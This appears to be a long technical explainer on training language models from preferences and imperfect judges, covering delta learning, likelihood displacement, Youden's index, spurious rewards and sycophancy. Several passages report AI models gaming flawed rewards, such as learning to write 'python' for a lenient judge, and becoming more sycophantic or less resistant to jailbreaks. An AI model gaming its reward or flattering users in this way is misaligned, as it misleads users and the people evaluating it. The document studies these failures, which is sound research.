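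The annotators were also pricing answers to other people's questions. A healthy student might offer little for accurate advice about a rare disease, even though the person who asked would pay a lot. Bonuses for agreeing with other annotators may have encouraged them to guess the usual price instead of stating their own. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. Some of the labels aren't prices, because the researchers also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

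### Inferring strength from response time

Response times are nearly free to collect. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Evidence builds up faster when the utility gap is larger, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. The model gives the same win rates as Bradley-Terry and also implies that:

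utility gap = 2 × (A's win rate − B's win rate) / average decision time

Here one unit of time is the average time needed to choose between two equally good answers. With a gap of 4, the better answer wins 98.2% of the time and a decision takes 0.48 units on average. With a gap of 8, it wins 99.97% of the time and a decision takes 0.25 units on average. The win rates are almost the same, but decisions take about half as long with the larger gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add information when preferences are strong.

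Recorded times also include time spent reading. If reading adds one unit to each time in the example, the formula gives gaps of 1.3 and 1.6 instead of 4 and 8. Researchers who study choices between images often subtract a constant to correct for this, but reading time varies with the text. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method so that small errors in this correction have little effect. Long chatbot answers could cause large errors, because people may spend far more time reading than deciding.

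In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) rank each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest instead of converting seconds into utilities, so a slow reader is compared only with themselves. They then train the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Their experiment on language models inferred preference strength from agreement between annotators, so it doesn't show whether response times work for long text.

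### Predicting the majority's choice

One analysis seems to suggest that strength is hardly worth recording. HelpSteer3 contains several annotators' choices for each pair of answers, along with their strength scores and written reasons. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* used one annotator's feedback from this dataset to predict the majority's choice. Most of the information came from that annotator's choice, and the score and reasons added only a little.

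This is a weak test of what scores could add to training. The annotator's choice counts towards the majority vote it is supposed to predict. If three annotators chose at random, each choice would still match the majority 75% of the time. The majority label also records only a direction, so even a perfect measure of importance couldn't improve the prediction. A score can help only by showing how likely the annotator is to be in the minority.

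The same analysis found that the written reasons do contain information about strength. They supplied 0.89 bits about the size of an annotator's score beyond what the choice revealed, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons between annotators. (One bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin flip.)

### When the extra label pays

If pricing a pair takes 10% longer, a developer gets about 9% fewer pairs for the same budget. At the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, losing 9% of 300,000 comparisons would reduce the gain in reward by less than half a percent. Even a small benefit from prices would therefore make up for the lost pairs. Whitfill and Slocum gave both methods the same number of pairs, so they didn't test this tradeoff directly.

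The benefit depends on what the developer does with the reward model. If it only has to pick the best answer to each prompt, knowing the strength of a preference helps mainly by reducing noise, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that allowing ties provides most of that reduction. Prices are more useful when improving a policy on some prompts makes it worse on others. The best evidence for this comes from the 401 trials in which annotators judged whole models, because the results of the full training run were less certain.

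A developer doesn't have to collect a strength signal for every pair. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that their method treats a comparison without one exactly as Bradley-Terry training does, so one dataset can include comparisons with and without strength signals. The signals are most useful for pairs whose stakes differ most, such as those involving dangerous medical errors and those involving small improvements in style. Dangerous errors may be rare in a random sample, so the developer would have to look for them deliberately.

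## How fast and how far a correct direction moves a model

Plain comparisons can teach a model a lot, even when the model already writes better answers than either one in each pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", can be enough to improve a model when imitating the better answer would make it worse. Its experiments are the strongest evidence that the direction of the preference matters more than the quality of the examples.

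### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback preference dataset and removed every answer written by a model that people rated about as highly as Llama 3.2 3B, or higher. They trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs, either to imitate the preferred answers or, with DPO, to make those answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, imitation lowered the score from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

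In a second experiment, the preferred answers came from the 8B model itself and the rejected answers from the 3B model, so the training data contained nothing better than the 8B model could already write. The 8B model's score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the researchers reversed the pairs, it fell to 63.2. These changes are small, but the reversal suggests the gain came from the direction of the pairs and not from extra training.

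The largest test copied the training of Tülu 3, an open 8B model. Its developers had collected answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues used a 3B Qwen model to write every preferred answer and a 1.5B Qwen model to write every rejected one, with no judge, assuming that the larger model is usually better. Both datasets were used to train the same checkpoint, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on the Qwen pairs raised the average to 63.4, and training on the original data raised it to 63.0. The 3B model that wrote the preferred answers averages only 57.5. The 63.4 is the best of five runs, so the lead of 0.4 means little, but the cheaper pairs clearly did about as well as the original data.

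GPT-4o agreed with the assumption about size on 80.5% of the pairs, so by its standards about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices gave a score of 62.9, which was no improvement.

The size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers did matter, though. The researchers made 21 datasets from different pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The gains grew with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. A developer following this recipe has to choose two models whose answers differ enough in quality, but doesn't have to record how much better each answer is.

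### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in a simple setting, logistic regression. Each model is a list of weights that sorts random points into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct ones. A student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes on the student cancel. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. With both teachers' weights scaled to length 1, the average over all points is:

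average update ∝ better teacher's weights − worse teacher's weights

The better teacher's weights point more strongly in the correct direction, so subtracting the worse teacher's weights leaves some of that direction. This holds even if both teachers are worse than the student. The update also contains the teachers' errors, which do the most harm when they match the student's own. With thousands of weights, the errors of unrelated models are nearly at right angles, so they rarely match. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, having more than 2,000 weights is enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to improve the student.

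The improvement can be tiny. If the errors of the student and the two teachers are unrelated, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. Training for about twice as long brings it back to 80%, and training indefinitely lowers it to 57%, below both teachers. The gain is larger if the teachers make similar mistakes, because these cancel in the subtraction. If the teachers' errors pointed in exactly the same direction, the student could reach 87%. This may be one reason pairs of models from the same family work well.

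### What else the difference contains

Other researchers have since found that delta learning also works for mathematical reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking any of them. The 8B model improved about as much as when they used solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and checked which were correct.

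Lee and colleagues also tried all four combinations of right and wrong solutions from a single model. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. A general effect of training could also explain part of these small gains.

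Two models differ in many ways, and training on their answers can transfer unwanted differences. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 7B used 125,000 pairs in which a 32B Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6B one wrote the rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised it to 35%, and training on those pairs with the preferences reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

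The preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. But the 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model, and across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates predicted well how often the trained model gave in. Training a model to imitate the preferred answers increased the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

Geng and colleagues saw something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Their best data lowered the model's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The 3B Qwen model is worse at resisting jailbreaks than the 1.5B one, so the direction of the pairs was wrong on this measure.

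A model can also learn differences in style instead of differences in quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who picked the answer with bullet points as the preferred one, and flipped a coin when both or neither had them, would be right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models would not change this.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that preference data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised a 1B model's average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge beat single pairs for three of the four models they tested, but did much worse than the judged data. Geng and colleagues had better results with single pairs, matching the judged data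 for OLMo 2 7B as well as for Tülu 3. The two teams trained different models and mostly used different pairs, so success seems to depend on the pair.

Researchers also disagree about how much the preferred answer's quality matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that it matters more than the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues found that better preferred answers help until they reach the level of the model being trained, and add little beyond that. *Olmo 3* (2025) supports the view that the gap matters. Its developers saw no improvement from using better models to generate the answers until they also made sure that the rejected answers were clearly worse.

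### A comparison contains no stopping point

Geng and colleagues also tested delta learning on the number of bold section headings in an answer. They asked a 3B Llama model to include bold sections and trained it on answers with fixed numbers of them.

| Training | Sections in preferred answer | Sections in rejected answer | Average sections written afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
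| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

After learning to prefer three sections to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The researchers counted more sections as better, so the direction was right by their definition. They tried several training settings and kept the best, which probably favoured extreme results. But a developer who wanted well-organised answers could have collected the same comparisons, because three sections would beat two whether the ideal number was three, six or eighty.

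Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for the policy that DPO and RLHF would reach with perfect training, if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts:

new odds of A against B = starting odds × (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^β

Here β is the optimisation pressure. Chen and colleagues write the exponent as 1/β because their β is the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse. If 73% of people prefer A and β = 1, training should multiply the odds by 2.7 and then stop. If everyone prefers A, the odds should grow without limit, whatever the value of β. Disagreement therefore gives training a stopping point, but the bold-section data contained no disagreement, since three sections always beat two. In ordinary datasets, which have one judgment per pair, only opposite labels on similar pairs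 can provide a stopping point.

In practice, developers use information from outside the comparisons to decide when to stop training, much as they shrink signSGD's steps on a set schedule. Geng and colleagues went through their data only once, tried several step sizes and amounts of data, and kept the version that scored best. Using part of their 264,806 pairs usually worked slightly better than using all of them. *Olmo 3* reports that performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference data, so no single stopping point was best for every task.

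The data can also provide a limit if it includes answers that go too far. If answers with six sections beat those with three and those with twelve, that would show that the ideal number is between three and twelve. But a developer has to know which kinds of excess to include, and might not think to collect an answer with eighty headings.

### Speed depends on the gaps between scores

When developers train on a reward model's scores, the order of the answers doesn't determine how quickly the policy improves. Razin and colleagues explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt are spread:

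reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

The averages weight each answer by how often the policy gives it. Suppose the policy gives the panicking presenter the warm reply and the blunt reply about equally often, and almost never tells them to call in sick. A reward model that scores these three replies 0.51, 0.50 and −1 ranks them correctly but barely separates the two that the policy usually gives, so the reward variance is only about 0.000025. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the variance would be about 0.25. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, these wider scores would make the odds of the warm reply against the blunt one rise about 100 times as fast at first.

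Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a reward model that misorders nearly every pair can improve the policy quickly if it gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy already produces occasionally.

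Multiplying all the scores by 100 would speed up training in the example, and GRPO's rescaling of each group's scores has a similar effect. But rescaling also magnifies tiny differences between scores that may just be errors.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B model and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale. The sixth model ordered every pair correctly but had a reward variance of 0.11. The other five correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, but their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

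The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the others. In the first couple of passes through the data, a less accurate reward model did better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the researchers deliberately gave the perfectly accurate model a low variance. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

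Moving a model quickly helps only if the direction is right. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance one increased the reward it assigned the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because the variance depends on which answers the policy gives. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can turn into losses.

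### Where the probability goes

DPO has a further problem, because its loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. Suppose a policy gives the preferred answer 40% of the time, the rejected answer 40% and a third answer 20%, and training changes these to 20%, 1% and 79%. The preferred answer is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one, and with β = 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. But the policy gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and it usually gives the third answer, which was not in any comparison.

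In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. This is harmless if the answer that gains probability is as good as the preferred one. When they trained Llama 3 8B to answer "Yes" instead of "No" to a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. When they trained a 1B model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

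A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a word becomes more likely when its list matches the model's internal state. Suppose each list is a single number, +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of (−1) − (−2) = +1. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it raises the probability of "Yes" the most. Real models use thousands of numbers per word, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same subtraction determines which words gain probability. When the two answers are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards something quite different.

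The same thing happened when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Every prompt called for a refusal, and the labels always favoured a refusal over a harmful answer. But the models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and a 2B Gemma model's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

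The researchers prevented the drop by training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal representation. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Reinforcement learning with a reward model has another safeguard, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes and can penalise a bad answer that is neither of the two in the pair.

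Likelihood displacement may also explain why two datasets made Geng and colleagues' 8B model worse. In both, a 72B model wrote the preferred answers and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Training made both kinds of answer less likely. Even the rejected answers were much better than the 8B model's own, so Geng and colleagues suspect that training discouraged good behaviour.

### Pairs that trained models still rank wrongly

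In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether models trained on preferences, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, gave preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Most did so for fewer than 60% of the pairs in common datasets. On one dataset, four models ranked 53% or 54% of pairs correctly after an adjustment for length. By the formula above, perfect training at typical settings would have brought three of them to 97% or 98%.

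The starting policy explains much of this. Suppose it makes the preferred answer a thousandth as likely as the rejected one. Training could raise that ratio 100-fold, which at β = 1 would bring the loss down to 0.01, and the preferred answer would still be only a tenth as likely as the rejected one. In an experiment with a 2.8B model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on new data was lowest.

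A low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Each additional word lowers an answer's probability, so a good long answer may rank below a bad short one. Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

More recently, Curci and colleagues found another reason not to judge a model's quality by its success on the training pairs. They measured how often training had raised the preferred answer's length-adjusted probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. This accuracy was about 27% higher with data from single pairs of models than with judged data from many models, but the models trained on single-pair data did worse on benchmarks. In the data from one of these pairs, formatting alone distinguished preferred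 from rejected answers to maths questions almost perfectly.

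## When training runs in the wrong direction

When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs of answers, the model got slightly worse instead of slightly better. In 2019, OpenAI reversed a reward by accident, with a larger effect. Its researchers were using human feedback to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text. A code change flipped a minus sign, so training rewarded the text that annotators rated lowest. Annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. Its output was still fluent because training also kept it close to natural language. The researchers were asleep and did not stop the run. Writer, an Effective Altruism Forum user who worked on a video about the incident, traces the story to a section of OpenAI's paper titled "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". OpenAI's post about the project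 warns that a bug in any one component would break the whole system.

The annotators' labels were right in that case, and a developer can correct a minus sign after noticing it. A judge that favours bad answers can also reverse training, but the code will look correct.

### Youden's index

Developers often train on a simple pass or fail for each answer. The judge may be a person, an AI model or a program that runs tests. Youden's index, J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones:

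J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted

A perfect judge has a J of 1, a coin flip has a J of 0, and a judge that is always wrong, like OpenAI's reversed reward, has a J of −1. If verdicts are flipped at random at a rate of η, J is 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which the flips shrink the average label.

J also applies to judges that make one kind of error more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives figures for two judges on a mathematics benchmark. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of good answers and accepted no bad ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of good answers and accepted 33.6% of bad ones, so its J was 0.50.

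Rad and colleagues work out how J affects training with GRPO. Let σ be the standard deviation GRPO uses to rescale rewards, and let p be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are bad. Suppose the judge accepts good answers at rate a and bad ones at rate b.

1. The average reward is a(1 − p) + bp, which equals a − Jp.
2. A good answer earns a on average, so its average advantage is Jp/σ. A bad answer earns b, so its average advantage is −J(1 − p)/σ.
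3. These advantages differ by J/σ. Weighting them by how often each kind of answer occurs, the log odds of a bad answer fall in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ.
4. A small change in the log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Together these steps give:

rate of change of p = −step size × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives both kinds of answer, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. The share of bad answers falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards one if J is negative. If J is zero, training has no average direction and the policy drifts.

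The size of J affects how fast the model learns. Suppose half the answers are bad, and a judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so J is 0.5. The share of bad answers then falls half as fast as it would with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, errors change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome.

With the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy, training instead settles between the extremes, at a better policy than the starting one if J is positive and a worse one if J is negative. Without GRPO's rescaling, the exact solution for penalised training multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^(β × J). If half the answers are good at the start and β = 4, a perfect judge raises the share of good answers to 98%, a judge with a J of 0.5 raises it to 88%, and one with a J of −0.5 lowers it to 12%. Longer training would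 not close the gap between 88% and 98%.

### Tests on a coding model

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using about 10,000 Python problems. They treated each problem's test results as the truth and randomly reversed some of them to create judges with known error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight answers per prompt and no penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt.

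| J | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of training changed where the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a value so close to zero, and a side effect may have contributed. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write longer answers and that their software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

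The experiment gives less support to the claim about fate, because the imperfect judges with positive J produced weaker models than the perfect judge, and the runs were too short to show whether those models would have caught up.

The two judges with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections. The equation suggests why. When only 13% of answers are good, the judge that accepts no bad answers rarely gives a reward, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. Learning should then be about 2.3 times as fast as with the judge that accepts 70% of bad answers.

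### What the equation assumes

J applies only to pass/fail rewards. Training also works only if the model sometimes produces correct answers, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Even with a perfect judge, the share of bad answers falls about 127 times more slowly when 99% of answers are bad than when half are.

The strongest assumption is that the judge makes errors at the same rate on all good answers, and at the same rate on all bad ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the judge wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct judge. A judge with this flaw can have a J close to 1 at the start of training if few answers contain the word at that point.

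Errors can also cluster by prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that Rad and colleagues, like several other teams, treat errors as independent. But a program that rejects one correct answer because of its notation will probably reject similar answers to the same prompt. If it rejects the whole group, the model learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO, because all the rewards are equal.

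### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

A judge can be right most of the time and still have a negative J. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 5% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 5 of the 100 correct ones and rejects 810 of the 900 incorrect ones, so its accuracy is 81.5%. But its J is −0.05, so training on its verdicts makes the policy worse. As the policy produces more incorrect answers, the judge's accuracy rises towards 90%, because it rejects 90% of them.

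A judge that rejects everything would start with an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0. A judge that accepts all the good answers and 30% of the bad ones would have an accuracy of only 73% but a J of 0.7, making it by far the best of the three for training.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. Such thresholds don't carry over to other tasks, because accuracy depends on the share of good answers as well as on the judge.

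### One judge, several kinds of prompt

J can also differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones on most questions, so J is 0.7. On questions about popular misconceptions, it accepts 30% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, so J is −0.3. If those questions make up a tenth of the prompts, and half the answers to every question are good, the overall J is 0.6. Training would improve the policy on average while reinforcing the misconceptions.

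The overall figure can even be positive when J is negative on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard:

| Prompts | Share of answers that are good | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 90% | 88% | 92% | −0.04 |
| Hard | 10% | 8% | 12% | −0.04 |
| All | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |

This judge's scores track how easy the prompt is rather than how good the answer is. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so training would make the policy worse on both easy and hard prompts.

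A negative J on some prompts does less harm if those prompts have nothing in common. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of mathematics questions, so J was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest. A 7B Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a benchmark, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards, presumably because nothing distinguished the questions with reversed rewards from the others. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. Questions about misconceptions do share features, so a model could learn to treat them differently.

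Real errors are often concentrated in particular problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines coding tasks whose tests let some incorrect programs pass. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks removed about half of the wrongly rewarded answers, although in some of those cases the stricter tests used for comparison were at fault. Gupta and Joshi also report that a judge working without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

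### Random rewards that improved some models

A random reward has a J of 0, so a model should learn nothing from it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards decided by coin flips. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and "incorrect" rewards by 24.1.

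For the incorrect reward, the researchers took questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only answers that matched it. This was not the exact opposite of the correct reward. The researchers suggest that many of the rewarded answers were close to the truth, so the reward often reinforced sound reasoning. It also taught the model to format its answers so that the checking program could read them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a truly reversed reward on newly generated arithmetic problems, and performance collapsed quickly, as the theory predicts for a negative J.

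Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word, typically to 20%. A word with a probability of 50% can rise to at most 60%. A word with a probability of 85% never reaches its upper limit, because 120% of 85% is more than 100%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of problems right when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

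Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues caution that large gains on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. When they gave the same 7B model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could complete any problem this way on a benchmark released after the Qwen model. On the new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise explains the gains as a switch to memorised answers.

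Memorisation and clipping may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words in their runs, and that accuracy often rose when they turned it off. Random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and a version of Llama 8B trained on a stronger model's answers. They argue that strong models benefit because these models give fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But a random reward also penalises correct answers, and in their formula the average push on correct answers is exactly zero. Their argument may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation, because they report signs of it on MATH-500 in both models used to make that version.

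Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) test the starting model's role most directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B on the same fixed answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the earlier version started at 2.5% and reached 9.5% in its best run. The later one started at 13.5% and reached 80%.

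The later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and that best run accounts for most of the gain. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

These results fit the prediction of drift better than they first seem to. When J is zero, training has no average direction, but individual runs still move, and some models need only a small change to start using an ability they already have. Identifying the best of 16 runs also requires correct answers. In practice, a developer might mistake an improved benchmark score for proof that a judge has a positive J. This matters for research too, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

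### Whether the data can reveal the sign

Calculating J requires knowing which answers are good, and the judgments alone don't show this. Agreement between annotators doesn't help, because under the formula for random mistakes, two annotators who agree 68% of the time could each be right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make a more general version of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a way of turning goals into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who always picks the warm reply to the panicking presenter may like warm replies and pick what they like, or may like blunt replies and always pick the reply they like least. Both accounts predict the same choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing the sign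 of every utility and replacing the increasing link function with its decreasing mirror image leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The second account is just the first with two minus signs added, so we can't settle the matter by preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that several absurd accounts, including one in which the person has no preferences, are almost as simple as the simplest account that fits.

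Asking people what they want may not reveal their goals, because their answers are also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their goals might also describe them backwards. Evolution gives some reason to doubt that people are like this, since animals that reliably did the opposite of what they needed would have died out. But this argument only connects behaviour with survival, and connecting survival with what people value requires a further assumption.

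A better reply is to accept the proof and add a modest assumption, that people usually pick what they prefer when the choice is easy. Hardly anyone doubts that a person who pulls their hand off a hot stove dislikes being burned. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that observers need assumptions beyond the behaviour itself, since some assumptions are less doubtful than others. The assumption rules out the possibility that a person fails at everything. But it doesn't show the direction of the preference in hard choices, such as between a correct medical answer and a persuasive wrong one, where people may make the same mistake most of the time.

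### Auditing a judge

When experts or reliable tests can establish which answers are correct, a developer can measure a judge directly. Estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 independently verified cases

The developer needs this many for each kind of prompt, because they can't use a sample of programming questions to estimate the judge's errors on medical ones.

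Measuring J takes more care, because a random sample may contain few good answers. If only 10% of answers are good, a sample of 385 will contain about 39 good ones, and the estimated acceptance rate for good answers could be off by 16 points. With 385 good and 385 bad answers, each rate would be accurate to within five points and J to within about seven. Finding only the sign of J may take fewer cases. For the judge that accepts 5% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, about 210 of each would typically put the estimate of J two standard errors below zero.

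The verification must not share the judge's errors, so adding more AI judges may help little. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. They recommend measuring J on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because the error rates can change. One judge's rate of rejecting bad answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Its J was then at most 0.17, even if it accepted every good answer.

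An audit of this size can also miss the rare, highly rewarded errors that training amplifies. If the judge wrongly accepts a type of answer that accounts for one in a thousand answers, a random sample of 385 has a 32% chance of including at least one.

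## Consistent bias under strong optimisation

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat, and adds that the answer is probably yes. One reply agrees and invents an explanation, while another correctly explains that muscle can't turn into fat. Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy, and annotators sometimes prefer it, perhaps because it sounds kinder or because they share the belief.

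Suppose annotators favour the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. Suppose also that the starting policy agrees in 30% of its answers. The exact solution for penalised training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5 × β):

| Optimisation pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
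| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
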